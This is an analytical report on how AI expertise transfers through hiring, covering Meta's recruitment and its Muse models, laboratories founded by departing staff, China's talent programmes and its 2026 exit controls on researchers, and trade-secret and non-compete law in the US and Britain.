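One reason to credit the recruits is that Meta was already very rich when Llama 4 failed, so money alone had not produced a good model. Meta says its team spent nine months rebuilding its training methods from the ground up, so the work began at about the time the recruits arrived. It also says the new methods match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. Better methods usually reduce the computing power needed by a factor of three or four each year, so Meta's gain in one year would be roughly three times the usual one. But the figure is Meta's own, and it may be large partly because Maverick was inefficient.

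Other laboratories' results also suggest that computing power alone is not enough. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which scores 147.4. Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scores 145.6. xAI thus used over 100 times as much computing power for a score less than two points higher. Moonshot had four more months to learn from other laboratories' work, but that also suggests that know-how matters, whether or not it came from people who changed laboratories.

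Money may explain improvements in Meta's models, because the company's hiring coincided with an enormous building programme. The Next Web puts Meta's capital spending for 2026 at $115–135 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure. The recruits could test more ideas than their predecessors, and at a larger scale. If Meta had hired the same people without buying more chips, many of their ideas might still be untested.

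Part of the improvement also came from a publicly available method. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek had published its approach to training one in January 2025. Comparing three pairs of models gives a rough idea of what this kind of training adds.

| Laboratory | Model without reasoning | Reasoning model | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, 133.1 | R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
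| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 5.5 |

Six points would be almost a third of the 19.5-point gap between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark. Meta could probably have gained those six points with the staff it already had, although it had not done so by April 2025.

Meta also reorganised as it hired. It dissolved the Llama team, put a newcomer, Wang, in charge of its replacement and split the new unit into four groups. Existing staff might also have done better under the new structure. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) reports that current and former employees described early research problems and difficult internal politics in Wang's first year, so the reorganisation caused problems as well.

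A recruit's start date can at least rule out some contributions to a model. Tulloch joined in October 2025, six months before Muse Spark's release, and could have influenced it. Joshua Gross, another founding member of Thinking Machines, joined in March 2026, too late to have shaped the model's basic design.

The recruits probably helped restore a failing programme, because Meta did better than its rivals after hiring them and had failed before despite having plenty of money. But the gain of three to six months is an upper limit on their contribution, since the extra chips, the published methods and the new management also contributed to it.

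Meta could separate these causes much better than an outsider can. It could train two small models with the same computing power, one with the Llama 4 methods and one with the new ones. Then it could remove the new methods one at a time, measure how much worse the model performs without each, and check who proposed each method and whether it was already public. To test the effect of distillation, it could train models with and without data from other companies' models. These trials would cost little compared with the recruits' pay, and any laboratory considering another hiring drive could run them.

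### Meta at the end of 2026

Meta has released stronger models since July. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, ranked a preview of Muse Spark 1.3 behind only two Anthropic models. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. Meta trained it in its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre. In Meta's published results, it matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

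After Llama 4, independent scores are worth waiting for. If Muse Wonder scored 162 on the July ECI scale, it would have come out four months after Claude Fable 5 reached that level. The frontier has since advanced. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. By November, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, those two models had taken the lead. Meta ends the year close to the best laboratories but without the top ECI score.

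Meta's small models may be better evidence of skill, because a company cannot make a model efficient just by buying more chips. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (Meta, 2026) claims that Muse Ember, released in November, matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task. However, the cost to the user depends on the price a company sets, and Meta can afford to charge very little.

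Meta released Muse Wonder more than a year after the hiring drive began, and by then it had far more computing power. An evaluator can attribute less of a later model's improvement to what the recruits knew when they arrived.

### Laboratories that leavers founded

When a group leaves to start its own laboratory, the new laboratory has no earlier programme to restore, so all its early know-how comes from its members, public sources and whatever it can buy. Anthropic, Mistral and Thinking Machines all began this way, with very different results.

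| Laboratory | Where founders had worked | Lag at selected releases | What it had besides people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 4 months in July 2023, none in February 2024 | Billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and access to their chips |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | 11 months in February 2024, 3 in July 2024, 16 in April 2026 | About €105 million before its first model, and much more later |
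| Thinking Machines | Mostly OpenAI | 9 months in July 2026 | About $2 billion, and its own training product, Tinker |

Anthropic is the best example of a group carrying know-how out of a laboratory. Its Claude 3 Opus was the first model to match GPT-4 on the index, nearly a year after GPT-4's release, and Claude Fable 5 set a new record in June 2026. But Anthropic was about three years old when it matched GPT-4, and it had hired many other people by then. Its investors were also willing to fund increasingly large training runs. A group with the same knowledge but a tenth of the money could hardly have kept up for so long.

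Mistral's founders, two of whom had worked on Meta's Llama, quickly showed that they could train a good small model. In September 2023, a few months after founding the company, they released Mistral 7B, which scores 111.8. Meta's Llama 2 13B, released two months earlier and almost twice the size, scores 105.6, although the margins of error overlap. By July 2024, Mistral had a much larger model that was within about three and a half months of the frontier.

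Mistral then fell behind, even though its founders were still there. It may have chosen to sell cheaper models to businesses instead of competing for the highest score. It is just as plausible that Mistral lacked computing power, because the founders' experience would have helped most while good models were still fairly cheap to train. In either case, the know-how that brought Mistral close to the frontier in 2024 did not keep it there.

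Thinking Machines lost much of its founding team before it released a model. By April 2026, five of the founding group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI. Yet in July, 17 months after its public launch, the company released Inkling and Inkling-Small. Inkling-Small scores 150.2, which puts it nine months behind the frontier, compared with seven months for the Muse Spark model that Meta had released six days earlier.

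This counts against the view that those nine people held the know-how. Thinking Machines did not need all nine to get within about two months of a much richer company that had hired five of them. It still had its chief scientist, John Schulman, and presumably kept the code and data they had worked on. Those who left may also have written down enough of what they knew, or taught it to colleagues. The company might have done better had they stayed, but it still trained a strong model after they left.

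Successful companies are easier to study than failed ones, which biases this comparison. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results from at least four tests, so a group that left a laboratory and never finished a model has no score. Some of those groups may have known as much as Anthropic's founders.

### Studies of hiring and company performance

Studies of thousands of companies don't rely on a single case, but they measure sales, productivity or share prices, not how well a company trains a frontier model.

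The gains of 8–13% that Baviskar and colleagues report come from a paper for an October 2025 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics organisation. They identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists, traced some 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers in the US, and counted how many each listed company had hired. In simplified form, they estimated

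log Y = α log K + γ log N + δ log T + controls

where Y is the company's output after subtracting the cost of what it buys in, K is its capital, N its number of employees and T the number of former students it has hired so far. Estimates of δ ranged from 0.062 to 0.13. The paper interprets this as a gain of 6.2–13% from doubling T. Strictly, doubling T multiplies output by 2 to the power of δ, which gives a gain of 4.4–9.4%.

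The formula also implies that each extra recruit matters less. A company that goes from one such recruit to two doubles T, but for a laboratory that already has 100, one more would add only about 0.1%. That estimate might be far too low for someone who knows a valuable algorithmic secret, because the formula treats all the former students alike.

Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge that companies that expect to grow may also be the ones that hire these students. Their strongest evidence of cause and effect comes from tracking companies before and after their first AI patent, rather than before and after a hire. The data cover only listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic are missing. Google is listed, but its accounts combine model training with advertising and its other activities.

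*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (October 2026) examines whether it matters where a company's AI staff come from. It gives each company a score that rises when it hires from companies that themselves have high scores. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the following year, after controlling for workforce size and assets. The association with earnings was weaker, at 1.3%, and not statistically significant by the usual standard. With the same controls, having more AI employees was associated with a slightly lower company value, so adding staff does not seem to explain the result.

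The study then compared 139 companies whose position in the network suddenly improved with similar companies whose position did not. The first group's value rose by about 10% relative to the others, but their earnings did not clearly rise. Investors may have been right to expect later profits from the new staff, or they may have been impressed by the hiring itself. Good prospects may instead have attracted both investors and recruits. A higher share price after a famous hire therefore doesn't show that a laboratory's models will improve. The data end in 2022, before most of the current competition for researchers.

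The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to measuring know-how that moves with people, because it examines how heavily a recruit's previous employer had invested in AI. The effect on productivity was around 0.5%, compared with 2–3% for ordinary information technology (IT) in earlier research. The AI effect is larger only after adjusting for the smaller share of AI workers, who made up about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with about 2% for IT workers.

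Wang and colleagues' finding that the benefit comes mainly from "flat" companies has a more serious problem. They measure flatness by dividing a company's employees by its management levels, counting at most 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees and 12 levels therefore scores about 8,300, while a laboratory with 600 employees and 6 levels scores 100. The measure mostly reflects size, so the result could mean that recruits from large companies bring more useful knowledge. They also measured how much each company experiments, but the effect of experimentation disappeared once they included flatness in the same equation. The study therefore gives an employer little basis for choosing between a candidate from Google and one from a start-up.

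## How China brings researchers back, trains them at home and limits their departure

Governments also compete for know-how. China recruits researchers from abroad, trains its own, and restricts their ability to leave. It greatly tightened those restrictions in 2026.

### State programmes for scientists abroad

China has launched more than 200 programmes to recruit scientists from other countries. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. Between 2011 and 2017, the plan's branch for younger scientists, Young Thousand Talents, offered more than 3,500 researchers, typically under 40, funding and benefits to move to China full-time, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Foreigners could apply, but most recruits were Chinese-born scientists with graduate degrees from abroad.

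Shi, Liu and Wang evaluated the Young Thousand Talents programme in the journal Science in 2023. They compared 399 scientists who accepted offers in the first four rounds with 73 who refused, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

| Before the move | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
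| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |

These percentages imply that about 56 of those who accepted and 65 of those who refused had a faculty post, so roughly 46% of the scientists with a post accepted, compared with 98% of those without one. Both rates would be lower if the study missed some people who refused. A senior researcher at a frontier laboratory already has a well-paid job and plenty of chips, and so would probably respond more like the scientists who had posts.

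Shi and colleagues then matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early achievement who had stayed at a university abroad. After moving, the returnees published 27% more papers than their matches. They were also last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a research group, on 2.4 times as many papers. Adjusting for funding and team size reduced this ratio to 1.4, so these two factors seem to account for about 70% of the extra last-author papers.

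Even after matching, the returnees may have been more eager to run their own groups. The study also measures what scientists produced in China, not the knowledge they brought. Still, it suggests that a recruitment programme works largely by giving capable people resources they could not get elsewhere. The returnees did especially well in chemistry and the life sciences, which need equipment and large teams. Training a frontier model requires a cluster that costs far more than a typical start-up grant, so in AI the most useful offers are likely to come from companies.

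### Three returnees

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang describe Yang as the lead author of widely cited papers with some of the world's most influential AI researchers. One of these, the 2019 paper on Transformer-XL, showed how a language model could use much longer texts. Moonshot's first chatbot attracted users largely because it could read very long documents. The company has raised more than $1 billion, and many American start-ups build on its Kimi models.

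The link between Yang's research and Moonshot's first product is unusually clear, but any competitor could have read about the method in the Transformer-XL paper. Yang probably also brought judgment about which methods would work at a larger scale and a reputation that helped attract staff and investors. Moonshot later used DeepSeek's published design for Kimi K2, so what Yang learned in Pittsburgh cannot explain all of the company's success.

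Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google and was the lead author of its 2016 paper on using neural networks for translation. In early 2025 Wu joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lead basic research in its AI division, Seed. Yao Shunyu earned a doctorate at Princeton and was the lead author of the 2022 paper that introduced ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. Yao then worked on agents at OpenAI, and in December 2025 Tencent made him its chief AI scientist.

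Most of what is publicly known about the expertise Wu and Yao brought comes from papers that their new colleagues could already read. Their unpublished knowledge was probably more valuable, particularly Yao's, since he had recently worked on products that OpenAI was still developing. But nobody outside the companies can say which methods, if any, they brought. Both employers put their recruit in charge of a large existing organisation with its own computing power. The offers resembled the Young Thousand Talents grants in that respect, but on a much larger scale.

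Conditions in the US also influence these decisions. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. China has also become more attractive because several Chinese companies now train models close to the frontier, whereas five or ten years ago the country had few places to work at the forefront of AI.

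### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a Chinese laboratory that relies heavily on people trained in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the researchers named on the lab's first five main papers, using OpenAlex, an open database that records the institutions researchers list on their publications. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution adds two papers, on the V3.2 and V4 models, and covers 356 authors.

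OpenAlex had affiliations for 271 of the 356 authors. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 would be 65% if the other 85 had also spent their careers in China, and 41% if none had. The database can also miss time abroad, because someone who took a master's degree in California and published nothing there would appear never to have left China.

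Among contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. That is lower than one might expect, since everyone in the study had worked on a paper from a Hangzhou company. Some may have been interns or outside collaborators who later went abroad. Some OpenAlex records may also be wrong because researchers share a name.

This result is consistent with the 87% stay rate that Sheehan and Zhuang found, because they followed people who were working in the US. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers and looked back at where they had been. Suppose 5,000 Chinese researchers work in the US, 4,500 (90%) stay, and 60 of the 500 who return join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's researchers would include the 60 who returned but none of the 4,500 who stayed.

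For the same reason, the study is weak evidence on whether long stays in the US make people less likely to return. Only 13 authors had spent five years or more there. Most of them went back, but the study could not have included the many people who spent five years in America and then joined Google.

### What a home-trained team implies

DeepSeek is evidence against the strong claim that a laboratory cannot keep up without hiring from frontier laboratories. In July 2026 it was only about eight months behind the best model, although most of its authors with known careers had never worked outside China. Those who had been abroad had not necessarily worked at a frontier laboratory.

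Foreign experience may still matter more at the centre of the company than these totals suggest. Thirty-one people, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, contributed to all seven papers. Only ten of them had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, compared with about 17 if the wider group's rate had applied. Some of the other 21 may have no recorded affiliation, so the difference could be smaller than it looks. The 80 authors who had worked at US institutions were also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. Citation counts are a poor measure of what someone knew when they joined DeepSeek, though, since the authors' median more than doubled in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers.

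DeepSeek's core team has been very stable. In 2025, 31 people had contributed to all five papers, and in 2026, 31 had contributed to all seven. Unless the researchers revised their older data, these are the same 31 people, since anyone who worked on all seven papers also worked on the first five. A paper can credit someone who has already left, but this continuity suggests that DeepSeek has kept much of the team-embedded knowledge that other laboratories lose when their teams break up. It could have built up that knowledge through its own experiments, as the Soviet bomb designers did.

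Returnees may also have passed know-how to researchers who never left China. Five of the ten researchers who returned to China in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample became professors at leading universities. If each trains ten doctoral students who never leave the country, all 50 would be counted as home-trained in a study of affiliations, even though they learned from someone who had worked in America. The émigré chemists also had their main effect through newcomers to their fields.

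DeepSeek could also learn from published papers, open models and rivals' products without anyone travelling. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, summarises a September 2026 report in which Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of misusing its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The requests contained conversations between the companies' own models and their users. Claude's answers could help train or grade a model. If DeepSeek used them that way, it had help that the Hoover study could not detect.

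DeepSeek therefore shows that a laboratory can get close to the frontier without hiring many people from the leading ones. We can't tell from this case how much sooner DeepSeek would have got there with 20 engineers from OpenAI.

### The cancelled sale of Manus

China's treatment of Manus shows how far the government will go to keep a team it considers valuable. Manus, launched in March 2025, is an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as coding and market research. Its developers built it on other companies' models, so their expertise was in making agents work, not in training a frontier model from scratch.

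Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Prior (2026) reports in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the company moved partly to avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain, that Manus would stop operating in China, and that most Manus employees were in Singapore.

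Chinese officials still considered the company within their reach after the move. According to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), the commerce ministry said in January that it would check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. In March, China's main economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country.

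On 27 April the agency banned the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement gave no reasons, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in the article that China regards AI talent and capabilities as "a core national security asset", and compared the ban with America's export controls and investment curbs.

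Meta had owned Manus for more than seven months by the time Manus announced in August that it would become independent again. Manus deleted some users' data from that period to comply with regulations, but the separation could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned from Manus staff, or what those staff had learned at Meta.

China may nevertheless have gained from the reversal. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the founding team was running the company again by September. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) described the company in October as competing in China again. If the team stays together, the government will have kept a working group as well as its individual members. But other founders may have concluded that they should leave before hiring anyone in Beijing.

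### Travel approvals and exit bans

The limits that China now places on AI researchers come partly from a published regulation and partly from arrangements known only through press reports.

| Measure | Whom it affects | What triggers it | Basis for the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval | Some founders, executives and senior researchers at private AI companies | The person's importance to national technology plans | Anonymous sources, May 2026 |
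| Approval for relatives | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | The executive's work | Anonymous sources, September 2026 |
| Exit ban under Article 4 | Any Chinese citizen | A breach of rules such as export controls that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council regulation, in force since 15 September 2026 |

China has long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, certain university researchers and heads of state-owned companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before going abroad. Business Today (2026) adds that officials decide who is covered based on relevance to national priorities as well as job title. Employees therefore may not know in advance which promotion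 or project will subject them to the controls. According to Prior, the technology news site The Information has reported that DeepSeek asked some staff to hand in their passports.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its exit and entry regulation on 31 July. Article 4 contains three grounds for stopping citizens from leaving (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, bilingual text). Two, for passport or border offences and for crimes abroad that harm national security, carry bans of six months to three years. The third, which has no stated time limit, covers people who break rules on export controls or the import and export of technology in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Under Article 6, officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can skip this if it might affect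 national security, which is likely to be the issue in many AI cases.

Prior writes that the restrictions target people in batteries, rare earths and AI, but Article 4 names no industry. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that the regulation does not create a general exit-approval system. In their reading, officials must identify a breach before restricting someone's exit, and the person's occupation or employer is not enough.

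If they are right, Article 4 cannot be the legal basis for requiring a DeepSeek researcher who has broken no rule to get approval before travelling abroad, let alone the researcher's children. The reported requirements must then rest on other powers or on pressure through employers. Someone who breaks an employer's travel policy may lose their job, but border officers can stop only people whom an authority has formally barred from leaving. Even without a formal ban, few researchers are likely to risk travelling without approval.

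More actions could also come to count as breaches. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation, remote access to a system or a file on a portable device might amount to an export of controlled technology. They single out employees who plan to join a competitor abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. If the controls become law, a researcher who explains a training method to a new employer overseas may be more likely to break an export rule, and so to fall under Article 4.

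The proposal would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app. DeepSeek and MiniMax have also completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. China is letting companies release finished models abroad while making it harder for the people who built them to leave. This fits the view that researchers know things a released model does not contain, but officials could simply want the foreign users and influence that open models bring.

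### Official reasons and the extension to families

The Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) lists the regulation's aims as orderly border management, the protection of travellers' rights, and the defence of national sovereignty, security and development interests. Much of the regulation has nothing to do with technology and instead covers matters such as travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that arrange documents. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises on trade controls, thinks Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for measures such as the one taken against Manus's management months before the regulation.

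On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had begun telling some technology executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, says that this is not a complete ban and may not apply to every restricted researcher's family, and that there is no evidence the Manus case directly caused the extension. Bloomberg's sources expect the list of restricted people to grow.

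According to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, the official explanation for the exit controls is that technology could leave the country through key staff or their close relatives. Outsiders suspect that the real purpose is to stop whole families from emigrating. That seems more plausible, since a researcher's child is unlikely to know how to train a model, while a researcher whose family has to stay in China has a strong reason to come back from a conference abroad.

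### The likely costs

Exit controls can protect current secrets. If a laboratory has found a method that its rivals will need six months to discover, keeping the five people who understand it in the country may preserve most of that lead. But a ban with no end date far outlasts most such secrets, so after a year or two it mainly prevents competitors from using those people's judgment.

Some know-how can still leave China despite travel restrictions. Researchers who cannot travel can publish papers or talk to friends abroad, and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods. The restrictions also reduce the know-how that comes in, because a visit can pass it on without anyone changing jobs, as happened with the TEA laser. A Chinese researcher who cannot attend a conference in San Diego, for example, misses conversations about which experiments failed.

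Bloomberg's reporting suggests that controls on departure may also lead ambitious engineers to go abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. Suppose a group of companies has 100 senior researchers and 1,000 junior ones, and that each year 5% of the seniors and 3% of the juniors leave the country. If controls keep all five seniors but raise the junior rate to 4%, the companies lose ten more juniors a year. They may be better off at first, because the seniors know the current methods, but a few years later some of those ten juniors would have been running projects.

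These numbers are invented, and the effect on junior staff could be much smaller. Good jobs at home may matter more to a new graduate than a restriction that might apply in ten years. The rules have been in force for less than three months, which is too short a time to measure the response. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who says outsiders will learn how China uses its wide powers only once there are cases. An early sign of a response would be a rise in the share of Chinese graduates who start doctorates abroad, or a fall in the average age of engineers who leave.

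The exit controls also make it harder for China to recruit. A researcher in California considering an offer from Beijing now has to ask whether they and their children could leave again if the job went badly. Researchers with the best alternatives have the most to lose by giving up that freedom, and they were already the most likely to refuse Young Thousand Talents. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than limits on capital. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," Prior quotes her as saying. China could raise its offers to make up for the risk, but this would make each recruit more expensive.

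## Limiting what departing staff take: contracts and lawsuits

Companies cannot ban anyone from leaving a country. When a researcher resigns, the employer can rely only on the contracts the researcher signed and on the courts. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, will not enforce a promise not to work for a competitor. The employer's legal options depend on whether the researcher leaves with files, with a particular secret in memory, or only with skill.

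### Files, remembered secrets and skill

The main US federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that a company suing under the act must show that it had a trade secret and took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means. The information must also have value because competitors do not know it and cannot easily find it out. The act allows a rival to discover the same method through its own experiments.

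| What the leaver has | Example | Protection under US law | Likely evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Source code in a personal cloud account | Yes | Upload logs, copies on a device |
| An identifiable secret in memory | The exact data mixture of an unreleased model | Usually, if the person discloses or uses it | Messages, or a rival's suspiciously fast progress |
| General skill | Knowing which noisy curve means trouble | No | None, because using it is lawful |

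Departing employees can be liable for using trade secrets they remember, even if they take no files. In 2008 Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* that a client list could be a trade secret even though a former employee had memorised it. In AI, it is harder to separate secrets from skill. A researcher who remembers that one unpublished method failed at large scale knows a secret. After seeing 50 such failures, the same researcher also has a sense of what will fail next, which a court cannot order them to forget.

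Some states let an employer argue "inevitable disclosure", meaning that a former employee could not do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. In a 1995 case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, a court kept a manager out of a job at a rival drinks maker for about five months on this basis. California rejects the argument. The federal act also bars courts from blocking a new job, or from setting conditions on it merely because of what the person knows.

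The law therefore leaves researchers free to take their judgment with them, the part of their know-how that stays useful longest. It does protect short facts about what works, but a former employer is unlikely to find out if a researcher mentions one in conversation.

### Confidentiality and invention agreements

New employees normally sign a promise to keep the company's information confidential and an agreement that the company owns what they invent at work. The confidentiality promise lets the company sue for breach of contract as well as theft of trade secrets. It also helps to show that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

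Both agreements have legal limits. In California, employees keep inventions they make in their own time without the company's equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the company's business. Courts there can also reject a confidentiality agreement that has the effect of a non-compete. An appeals court did so in *Brown v. TGS Management* in 2020, because the agreement was so broad that it would have kept a former employee out of his field. Under federal law, a laboratory also cannot use these agreements to stop anyone from disclosing a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

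### Non-compete clauses and garden leave

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a competitor for a set time after the job ends, whereas someone on garden leave is still employed on full pay.

California treats almost all non-competes as void, and since 2024 it has applied this rule wherever the employee signed the contract. Employees there can usually resign at once, so an employer can offer garden leave but has little power to impose it. Florida, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that allows non-competes of up to four years for well-paid staff.

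In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a near-total national ban on noncompete agreements to replace this patchwork, but a Texas court blocked it before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations on 12 February 2026, according to the Federal Register. It can still challenge individual employers, and Brightmine's *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC Continues Enforcement* reports that it intends to.

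British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. In April 2025 Business Insider, relying on former employees, reported that Google DeepMind used six-month non-competes for some British staff working on its Gemini models and twelve-month ones for some senior researchers. Google said it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone at DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about how to escape. Nobody outside Google knows how many people have served a full year.

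Britain may change its rules on non-compete clauses. A government working paper of November 2025 proposed limiting their length, banning them completely, banning them below a salary threshold, or combining a length limit with a ban below the threshold, according to Withers' *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* (2026). The CMA prefers the combination. Freshfields' *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts* puts the suggested threshold at around £125,140 a year. Many senior AI researchers earn more than that, so under the combined option only the time limit would help them. The working paper does not propose compulsory pay during a non-compete, which France, Germany and Italy require.

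The government had not chosen an option when the CMA responded in March 2026. In 2023 ministers promised to cap non-compete clauses at three months, but they did not introduce the cap before the 2024 election, according to Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). The cap would not have limited garden leave, so a laboratory could have responded by lengthening its notice periods.

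### How much garden leave protects

Suppose a researcher who earns $1 million a year resigns, knowing a method that will stay secret for another six months. If the secret has s months left and the leave lasts g months, the leave protects the secret for g or s months, whichever is shorter. In practice the employer has to guess s, so the last column of the table uses equal odds that the secret will last two, six or ten months.

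| Garden leave | Salary cost | Months protected if the secret lasts six | Average months protected if it may last two, six or ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $250,000 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | $500,000 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 12 months | $1 million | 6 | 6 |

The salary is small compared with the value of a good secret. In the earlier worked example, even a heavily discounted secret saved a rival about $130 million in a quarter. Three months of garden leave would deny the rival that saving at a cost of $250,000. The old employer does not gain the $130 million itself, but the leave would be worth the cost if keeping its lead were worth even 1% of that sum.

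Most departing staff do not know a secret of this kind. A laboratory that put 100 of them on leave for a year would spend $100 million, much of it protecting things its rivals already knew. It would do better to check which projects each person worked on in the last few months, and pay for leave only where an important method is still private.

If the secret lasts exactly six months, the second half of a year's leave does not protect it. The employer may still want those months because they keep the researcher's judgment from a rival. At the earlier figure of $10 million a quarter, that judgment would be worth $20 million to the rival, while the employer would pay another $500,000 in salary. But British courts have held since *Herbert Morris v. Saxelby* in 1916 that an employer cannot restrain someone merely to stop them using their general skill. To defend a twelve-month clause, DeepMind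 would have to identify information that stays valuable for about that long, and its reported six-month embargo on some papers would not help it show that.

### Effects on mobility, pay and new firms

Michigan banned non-competes until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track job changes among inventors in Michigan and in other states that did not enforce non-competes. After the repeal, inventors in Michigan changed jobs about 8% less often relative to those in the other states. The drop was larger for inventors with narrow specialities and for those whose skills were tied to their employer's technology.

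The non-compete clauses are the most likely cause of the drop in moves, because the legislature was not responding to anything inventors were doing. Michigan's car industry was changing at the same time, but the study accounted for that. The study tracked moves through patents, so it missed anyone who moved and never patented again. An 8% reduction in moves would not help a laboratory much in keeping its know-how, although specialists in training large models may resemble the inventors who were most affected.

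Non-competes can also drive people further away. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional Disadvantage?* that Michigan's inventors became more likely after the repeal to leave for states that did not enforce non-competes, especially if their work was influential. A British researcher who expects to be kept out of work for a year after leaving a job might start a career in California instead of London.

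Non-competes also lower pay. After Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015, mobility rose by 11% and new recruits' pay by 4%, according to *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022). Hawaii has a small technology industry, so these figures may not apply to places with many rival laboratories.

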